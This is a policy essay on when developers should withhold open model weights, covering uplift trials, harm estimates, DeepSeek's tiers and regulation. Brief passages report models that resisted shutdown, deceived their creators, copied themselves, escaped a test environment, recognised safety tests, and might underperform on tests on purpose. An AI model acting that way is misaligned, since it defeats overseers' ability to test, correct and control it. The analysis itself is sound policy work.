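The largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions each. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols, were trained only in safety and the use of language models, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

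The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without language models. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but its results are also compatible with models doubling a novice's chances. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that the high failure rate in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320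 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison but depends on a statistical model chosen after the trial. It is accurate to summarize the main result as "no significant uplift", but not as "no uplift".

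The trial can't show what later models do. Participants struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, errors a better model might not make. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a better model won't necessarily replace watching someone do the procedure. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same answers. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by then. A developer that waited for a trial like this before every release would wait most of a year for uncertain results, which would apply to a model that was already old.

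Results differ for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that needed no laboratory. It also reports that two earlier studies of attack planning, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant benefit. The 2026 result is reason for concern about how much newer models can help novices with computer-based tasks, but, as the three-stage example shows, it doesn't mean that a biological attack is four times as likely.

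The latest trial was largely inconclusive. The developer of a model called Beam compared how well it and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, and used the result to judge the marginal risk of release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the sample was small, one participant was a significant outlier and the results were not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because the two models could also perform alike if both helped a great deal.

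### Why published weights may need a lower threshold

So far the threshold has depended on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues argue that it should also depend on where the model runs, who can access it and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights changes the first two, because the developer loses control over access and even unskilled attackers can use a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

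Removable safeguards, a wider range of attackers and the loss of monitoring are all reasons to set a lower threshold for open release, but they don't determine how much lower it should be. A regulator could easily count the removable safeguards twice. If the developer has already tested the model with its refusals trained away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the score includes that part of the effect of publication, and lowering the threshold to allow for it would count it again. Only the other two reasons would then justify a lower threshold, because no test of the model can capture them.

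The threshold could rise or fall with society's ability to cope. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposed that developers disclose the new harms a model would enable and publish the weights once society had defences against them. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order, for example, a model that helps people design orders would be less dangerous. One critic objected that the search for possible harms has no natural end, and that nobody outside the company has much reason to build the defences or certify that they are ready. The post's author endorsed the plan only about halfway and conceded that it might amount in effect to a ban.

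Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through its developer's service and 2 when the developer publishes the weights. If the developer serves only customers whose identity it has checked, the factor falls to 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass such checks, and to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

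Their example is a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. For attacks that take over large companies' networks, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%. They take the 60% success rate from the simulated network and put the damage at $4 million per success:

> 5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Doing the same for nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion with public hosting. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. (The law applies it to damage from a single incident, so it's only a rough yardstick for a yearly total.)

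| How people reach the model | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year | Below $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | Yes |
| Hosted, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | No |
| Hosted, open to the public | 1 | $67.9 billion | No |
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | No |

The model passes when the developer hosts it for vetted customers, but fails both as an ordinary commercial service and when the developer publishes its weights. Extending access from vetted customers to the general public multiplies the harm by more than 200, and publishing the weights then only doubles it. On these figures, a government that restricted the open version but not the public service would ignore the much larger increase in harm.

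Doubling the harm estimate for publication changes the outcome only for models whose public hosting would cause between $500 million and $1 billion of harm. An estimate based on other numbers from the same paper falls in this range if it excludes all harm from high-volume crime such as phishing, uses the lowest estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, and replaces the 60% success rate with the 8.4% that Anterola and colleagues get by multiplying estimates for each stage. Public hosting then causes about $550 million of harm and passes, while publication causes about $1.1 billion and fails.

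Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the simulated network | 6 of 10 attempts | Measured, though an earlier evaluation found 3 of 10 |
| Yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide | $500 billion | An outside estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Division of that cost among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Assumed, and adjusted to add up to the total |
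| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Assumed |
| Exposure factors | 0.001 to 2 | Assumed, with no source |
| Help that AI gives defenders | None | Assumed |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their factors as targets for auditors to check. The last assumption matters a great deal because 73% of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Even if defenders stopped all of these crimes, public hosting would still cause about $18 billion of harm under the central estimates.

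A more basic problem is that the dollar limit and the benchmark would restrict different models. By the paper's own calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm if publicly hosted, nearly all from common crime, and twice that if its weights were published. A $1 billion limit would therefore prohibit open models far weaker than those the benchmark is meant to identify. Anterola and colleagues say their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar calculation, and it shouldn't. Their case for treating published weights more cautiously than hosted access is convincing, but the factor of 2 shouldn't be written into law.

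Z.AI has tried a less numerical approach. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release, and a red zone where release stops. They say Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This kind of threshold can delay publication without ruling it out.

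### Expected deaths against expected benefits

None of these measures weighs the danger against the benefits of openness. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to do that in biology. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it that June, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. He asked what would happen if developers published models that definitely could give that help.

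Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than in a world where such models exist only behind good safeguards. Most of that comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thought these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics much worse than Covid. He expects the worst cases to account for most of the expected deaths, and he calls the estimate very uncertain.

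If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt estimated that for ordinary economic benefits to cover that, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a hosted service, and he doubted that it would. This is a demanding test for the competition argument, because customers would have the model either way and only the gains from openness itself would count.

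Greenblatt nevertheless thought that release at this level was probably better than restriction, because of the much larger danger that AI systems would take control from humans. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that would die from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. He believed that open weights reduce the risk of takeover by letting researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

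The conclusion depends heavily on that 20%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it implies about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would have to lower that toll by about 0.006% to save as many lives as it took. If the expected toll were a thousand times smaller, the reduction would have to be about 6%. No one can measure an effect as small as 0.006%, or even tell whether it raises or lowers the toll. Greenblatt notes that open weights could also speed up AI progress in general, which he considers probably harmful.

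He didn't campaign for release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it either, and specifically not to urge companies to adopt a rule against publishing models that substantially help amateurs make such weapons. He wanted them to hold companies to their existing rules. His own threshold was higher. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by perhaps half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also said his case would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, which is a less harmful way to get the research benefit than publishing the weights.

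Several replies disputed the inputs. One commenter had looked for safety research using the largest open-weight models of the time and found very little, because researchers mostly used small ones. If so, developers could hold back the largest models and keep publishing small ones without losing much of the benefit Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt thought researchers would use bigger models as the tools improved, but agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

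Another commenter argued that terrorists almost never try to do as much damage as they could, since cheap and deadly methods already exist and go unused. Greenblatt accepted that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to reach his figures. Someone else thought 0.1% was too low. Another reply suggested that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in its tests, be published as harmless and then spread on its own. Open release would then add to the risk it was supposed to reduce. On the forum's sister site, a reader calculated that epidemics already cause about 2.4 million expected deaths a year, so Greenblatt's 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%, which is still a large number of deaths.

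Greenblatt's estimated death toll applies only to models that significantly help amateurs, and he put the chance that OpenAI's o3 was such a model at perhaps 35%. The laboratory trial, which began later that month and used leading models of the same period, makes it seem less likely that those models help significantly, but doesn't rule it out. The trial doesn't change the estimate for a more capable model.

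In August 2026 Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gave a different reason for not setting a threshold in advance. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack would then probably kill very few people, and governments would ban open weights in response. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that such attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one between those two points. He answers that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that large-scale hacking would alarm governments first anyway. But a ban imposed after the first attack would not take the model the attackers used out of circulation.

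## Setting the threshold relative to the best available models

A frontier-relative threshold compares a new model with the best models available at the time, so it moves as they improve. The developer only has to find out whether its model is better or worse than competitors' models at dangerous tasks such as hacking. Nobody has to decide in advance how much ability is too much, or estimate casualties and damage.

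DeepSeek adopted the clearest version of this approach in December 2026. It had earlier described itself, in a guide to its models, as "adhering to an open-source approach". In September 2025 a person familiar with the matter said that the company had also run internal evaluations of "frontier risks", according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Chinese companies did not announce the results of such work at the time. The new policy keeps the commitment to open weights, but for the first time sets out conditions under which DeepSeek would withhold them.

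### DeepSeek's three tiers

The policy summary on DeepSeek's website sorts models into tiers called L1, L2 and L3. The technology news site IT之家 and Liu describe them as follows:

| Tier | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
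| L3 | At or above the world frontier | A red-line analysis, documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The analysis estimates the risk left after mitigation and how far it is from that level. L3 would therefore let DeepSeek publish a model that matched the best in the world if it could document a wide enough margin. But the record is internal, so outsiders may never see the evidence.

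At L2 and L3, a model's rank determines only how carefully DeepSeek examines it, and the red line then determines whether DeepSeek releases the weights. A low rank exempts a model from the red-line analysis only at L1.

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each of its four risk areas, so a model could be L3 in hacking and L1 in biology. This is sensible because a model can be mediocre overall and still unusually good at virology. In practice, the strictest tier would have to govern the release, since a developer can't publish a model's weights and withhold only its hacking capabilities. DeepSeek also assesses open weights separately from its website and paid service, which lets it offer a model to customers while delaying the release of the weights.

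Under the scheme, OpenAI's gpt-oss would have been L2 in biology while DeepSeek's R1-0528 was its main open rival. Once the comparison included the newer models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI, gpt-oss's results were mixed, and DeepSeek's committee would have needed a rule for combining them to assign a tier.

Small differences in test scores are also unreliable. If two models each answer about 60% of a 200-question test correctly, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. This is a standard calculation that treats the two results as independent. A model could therefore fall into L1 or L2 depending on which questions the testers picked.

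### Testing against models that others control

DeepSeek can compare its models fairly with open-weight rivals because it can download them and remove their refusals, as an attacker would. It can't do this with closed models. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. DeepSeek may therefore have no way to test it. The closed models that DeepSeek can access will refuse many dangerous questions. If DeepSeek counts those refusals as failures, it will underestimate the frontier and place its own models in L3 too early, though this at least errs on the side of caution.

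The test of DeepSeek's own models could err in the other direction. DeepSeek switches off its hosted service's filters for the test, but any refusals a model learned in training would remain. An attacker could train those refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before testing it. (Liu says DeepSeek switches off the filters for every planned open release, while IT之家 lists this step only under L2.)

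Concordia AI found this weakness in V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's most advanced model, which it assessed at the company's request. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that the version released in August was substantially safer than the one from April, but that malicious users with enough technical skill could get around the mechanisms behind the improvements. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, and that it resisted being shut down in some cases.

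In assessing risk, DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between models that can deceive people and models that are also inclined to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted service, where the developer decides how the model behaves. It is less reassuring when the weights are published, because anyone who retrains the model can change its inclinations.

### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI did

Other Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn of 2026 without publishing anything so systematic. Ding and Anderson describe their measures:

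| Developer | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Kept the weights of the full version |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced the model's hacking functions before release |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced hacking ability in a similar way |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, then published the weights |

Tencent's reasoning fits a fixed threshold better than it fits DeepSeek's ranking. Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". If that is the concern, it doesn't matter whether a competitor has already published a better model.

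Removing a dangerous ability from a model preserves more competition than Alibaba's approach does. A business that wants a model for accounting or customer service loses nothing when the developer removes training material on breaking into networks, but it loses a lot when it can't download the model. Removing the ability could also move a model from L3 to L1 in hacking under DeepSeek's tiers, sparing it the stricter review. However, someone may be able to restore the ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

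The older model, Kimi K3, is also still available. It broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and researchers said this showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot's caution with K3.1 Pro limits only the risk that this model adds, because anyone who finds it inadequate for hacking can still use K3.

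The companies' broader safety statements don't specify when they would withhold weights, so a company could honour all of them and still publish any model. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Alibaba's principles for Qwen include reliability, privacy and human oversight, and that Tencent has a framework for data, algorithms and operations. Moonshot conducted a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

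### An export rule that followed open models

The US government had used a similar comparison almost two years before DeepSeek, but for closed models. Its export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more operations than the limit.

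The exemption for weaker closed models set the threshold relative to the best open-weight model available. There is little point in stopping a company from sending a foreign customer a model weaker than one the customer can download for free. Whenever somebody published a stronger open-weight model, more closed models would have become exempt without officials having to rewrite the rule.

Oddly, a company could need a licence to send the weights of a very powerful closed model to one customer abroad, but would not need one to give the same weights to everyone in the world. The rule was designed to keep secret weights away from particular countries, so it did not address which models were too dangerous to publish. It is a precedent for letting the best open-weight model determine how strictly a government treats other models, but not for restricting open release.

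The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so no official had to decide which of two models was more powerful. Disputes over that question would probably have made the scheme hard to run.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also uses the comparison. It exempts a developer from the code's commitment to protect a model against theft if people can already download a more capable one. In both cases the comparison is of general ability, which makes it cruder than DeepSeek's. A closed model that is less capable overall than the best open one may still be better at biology, and a thief would then gain by stealing it.

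### Publishing the weights later

Another version of the idea is delayed release, in which a developer keeps a model closed while it is at the frontier and publishes the weights once better models have appeared. Elon Musk's company xAI has described its practice in roughly these terms. When it published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, Musk said that the model had been the company's best the year before and that it would publish Grok 3's weights in about six months. He attached no safety test to this schedule, which suits a company that earns most of its money from its newest model.

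Delaying open release postpones the danger but does not remove it. If closed models first reach some level of hacking ability in January and developers wait a year before publishing equivalent weights, attackers can download that ability the following January. The benefit of the delay depends on how people use the year. Software companies can use it to find and fix flaws, and Z.AI's warnings before the release of GLM-5.3 were meant to help them do so. A few months may help much less with biological threats, because vaccines, stockpiles and laboratory controls take longer to put in place than a software update.

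The value of a fixed delay also depends on how fast models improve. Suppose ability at some task doubles every six months. Weights published a year late would then have a quarter of the frontier's ability, and weights published three months late would have about 71% of it. If ability instead doubled every three months, the same three-month delay would leave the open model with half the frontier's ability. The open model would be less competitive for customers, but attackers would still get any given ability only three months after it reached the frontier.

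A model that is "no longer at the frontier" can also still be far more capable than any open-weight model. Suppose the best closed model scores 80 on a hacking test, last year's closed model scores 75 and the best open-weight model scores 60. A simple delay rule would let the developer publish the older closed model. The best score among models that anyone can download would then rise from 60 to 75, which would greatly help attackers who could not get past the safeguards on closed models. DeepSeek's scheme handles this case better, because a model that scores 75 would be L2 and would need the red-line analysis regardless of its age.

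### How far open models trail

The distance between the best open-weight and closed models, the open-closed lag, determines how much room DeepSeek's middle tier has. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores and training compute of open and closed models and estimated that the best open ones were about a year behind. In October 2025 it instead used an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average lag of around three months, well below the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite.

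The Epoch figures come from different methods, so they don't show that open models made up nine months in less than a year, though some of the difference may come from real catching up. Researchers can also usually date only the models that developers announce. If a closed developer has a stronger model that it keeps to itself or gives to a few partners, open models are further behind the frontier than these estimates suggest. A general index also doesn't measure how far open models trail in hacking or biology, which are the comparisons DeepSeek's policy needs.

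A short lag would almost eliminate L2. Suppose the closed frontier gains one point a month on some test. With a year's lag, L2 covers the 12 points between the best open-weight and closed models. With a three-month lag, it covers only 3 points, which is less than the error on many tests. A modest improvement on the best open-weight model would then take a developer straight into L3, where DeepSeek demands the most evidence. Competition advocates might welcome the short lag but dislike its effect on the rule.

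The lag may soon grow. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and existing providers need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to this computing power. Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

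These limits would affect some open developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's processors. If DeepSeek kept up its pace while the others slowed, its last release could become the strongest open-weight model. Every real upgrade would then be at least L2, because DeepSeek would compare it with its own previous model.

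Delays at the closed companies would instead shorten the lag. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safety work. If open models improve while the best closed models don't, more open models will reach L3. DeepSeek would have to apply its strictest tier to a model that might have been L2 if Anthropic had kept to its schedule, even though the model would be no more dangerous.

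### What a ranking can't measure

An argument for a frontier-relative rule is that only a model that matches or beats the best open-weight one can raise the level of ability attackers can download. DeepSeek's rule concentrates scrutiny on those models. A small company that publishes a slightly weaker model doesn't need a team to estimate the probability of a pandemic. It can keep pace with the best open models at little cost, which addresses the concern about competition.

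But rank is a poor measure of danger. The best model in the world would be L3 even if every model were harmless. If the best open-weight model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, a slightly worse model could still be L1 and avoid the red-line analysis. When the weaker model is much easier to run, it is wrong to reply, as people usually do, that attackers would just use the stronger one. Few people have the chips to run K3, so a less capable model that ran on a laptop could help many more people with hacking. Someone comparing only test scores would miss this risk and classify the laptop model as L1.

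The rule also depends on every leading developer applying it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 in hacking and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is L2, so DeepSeek begins its analysis. Two months later, a competitor with no such policy publishes a model that scores 66. DeepSeek's model is now L1, and the company can release it without finishing the analysis or fixing any problems it had found, even though neither company has shown that a score of 65 is safe.

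Published weights can't be recalled, so the threshold below which weights are easy to publish can rise but hardly ever fall, and small increases in risk can accumulate. A developer that dislikes the conditions for L2 can also avoid the safety work by waiting for a less careful competitor to raise the threshold.

Developers could also end up in an easier tier by testing badly. A developer who makes little effort to bring out a model's hacking ability will get a lower score and may classify the model as L1. Even a developer acting in good faith could choose the wrong tier if the model deliberately did worse on the tests. Hoje Macau reports that researchers at Fudan University found that some leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's, could recognise when they were undergoing safety tests.

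Two modest changes would remove some of these problems. DeepSeek could apply its red-line analysis to L1 models as well, which would catch a weak but widely usable model. It could also refuse to move a model from L2 to L1 just because a competitor had published something stronger, which would make it pointless to wait for such a release. With either change, DeepSeek might hold back a model while its customers downloaded a more dangerous one from a competitor. To draw the red lines, DeepSeek would also have to decide how much risk is too much, a question the ranking was supposed to avoid.

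## Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and revise that decision as models and defences change. The people who built a model know the most about it, but their employer usually gains from releasing it. Legislators, agencies and standards bodies have less at stake in any one release, but they learn about the model later and take longer to act.

### Developers

Meta's framework of February 2025 works backwards from disasters. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, Meta describes outcomes it wants to prevent, the scenarios that could lead to them, and what a model would have to do to help. It then sorts models into three levels:

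| Level | What the model could do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, with no adequate way to reduce the risk | Stops development |
| High | Give significant help with a scenario, but not enough to carry it out | Withholds the model until safeguards lower the risk |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | May release the model |

The word "uniquely" makes the top level depend partly on Meta's competitors. If someone else's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. Meta also sets no numerical threshold for "significant" help. Its own leadership reviews the test results and decides whether to approve the release.

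Meta's staff can retrain unfinished versions of a model and inspect its training data, which outsiders cannot easily do. But Meta also has commercial reasons to release the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* notes that developers may release weights to make certain AI abilities cheap and widely adopted, or to increase demand for their other products. Both motives fit Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising.

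Under the framework, nobody outside Meta can overrule the decision, and outsiders may not learn how Meta reached it. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta released no assessment of its Llama 4 models against the framework when it published their weights in 2025, and the framework doesn't promise one. Meta has since been more selective. It withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its next leading model, in April 2026, and published those of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. A company may withhold weights because a model is dangerous or because it wants to sell access, and the framework gives outsiders no way to find out which.

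If every developer sets its own threshold, one company can also publish what another considers too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published R1, which scored higher on combined benchmarks. The example is limited, because a higher general score doesn't show that R1 had more knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic did sell access to Opus 4, with extra safeguards. But no common rule required DeepSeek to find out how dangerous R1 was.

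### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts all but the most powerful open models from some of its requirements. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Article 54 also exempts such developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

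Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model with published weights does not qualify if its licence restricts companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

Developers lose these exemptions if their model poses "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

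A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies. If the developer stops at 16 trillion tokens, the total is 0.96 × 10²⁵ and the presumption doesn't apply, although the two models would probably be about equally dangerous. The Commission can still designate a model below the line because of its abilities or reach. A developer above the line can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

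Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not prohibit them from publishing the weights or require them to get permission first, and it sets no maximum level of risk. Publishing the weights makes some of these duties harder. For example, a developer is unlikely to learn of an incident on someone else's computer, and so be able to report it, unless someone tells them.

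These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's courts can overrule it. Article 93 also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an order can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission should get some warning, because developers must notify it within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that they will.

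*Beyond the Binary* warns that the Act could create a two-tier system in which regulators examine closed models rigorously and similarly capable open ones hardly at all. The Act's text rules this out above the compute threshold. Below it, the gap is small, since closed developers only have to do some extra paperwork. The more serious weakness is that a dangerous model trained with little compute, whether open or closed, avoids the testing duties unless the Commission notices it.

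### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Covered models were those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

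The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which alarmed people who publish weights. Amendments limited this requirement to copies the developer controls. The original developer would still have had some responsibility for altered copies, unless someone else spent at least $10 million and a large amount of compute retraining them. That rule would have been hard on open developers, but it addressed a real risk, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million.

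Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a good objection to using compute alone, but the state could have answered it by adding a capability test.

Dario Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047 and had mixed feelings about the bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety rules to explain why. If a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy when it discovers this, but a law is much harder to change.

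### The bills before Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the main bill about open models now before the US Congress, sets no capability threshold for releasing them. Its stated purpose, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), is to have the Commerce Department promote open models made in America. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the bill on August 27, 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later and sent it to the full committee.

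Under the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the Commerce Department would identify what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those obstacles. It would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or nuclear weapons, and publish the results, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

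The bill defines "qualified" open models by nationality. US persons must have developed them and made them available, and models from covered nations or entities they control don't count. This definition would include an American model that could help someone make a pathogen and exclude a harmless Chinese one. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill of "blatant double standards". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair on this point because attackers can use a dangerous model wherever it was made. The foreign risk assessments could still be useful to whoever eventually sets a threshold.

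Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, bases developers' duties on what their systems can do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require the companies training the most capable models to plan for severe risks and submit to outside review. The bill grew out of a larger draft that would also ban states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois would then move to the federal level. If Congress got the threshold wrong, those states could no longer correct it with stricter laws.

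Legislators don't profit from releasing a particular model, but they get much of their information from companies that do. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply, while OpenAI's did neither. Voters and courts can overrule a legislature, though usually long after a developer has published the weights.

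### A regulator modelled on aviation

Amodei would give the decision to a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, and government power to block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

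The details are in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, where Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The second condition depends on the size of the company, which is a poor guide to the danger of an open model. A start-up that earned $300 million, spent $800 million on research and trained the most dangerous model in the world would not be covered. Whether the rules applied to Kimi K3 would likewise depend partly on how much Moonshot earned and spent on research. Exempting such a company might be tolerable if it ran a closed service with few customers, but anyone can download an open model, however small its developer.

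Amodei described the exemption differently in a July post for Anthropic, written after the dispute over K3. He called for testing "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" and favoured exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. A rule based on that post would cover the imaginary start-up's model. The June document accepts that a capability threshold may eventually be needed, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

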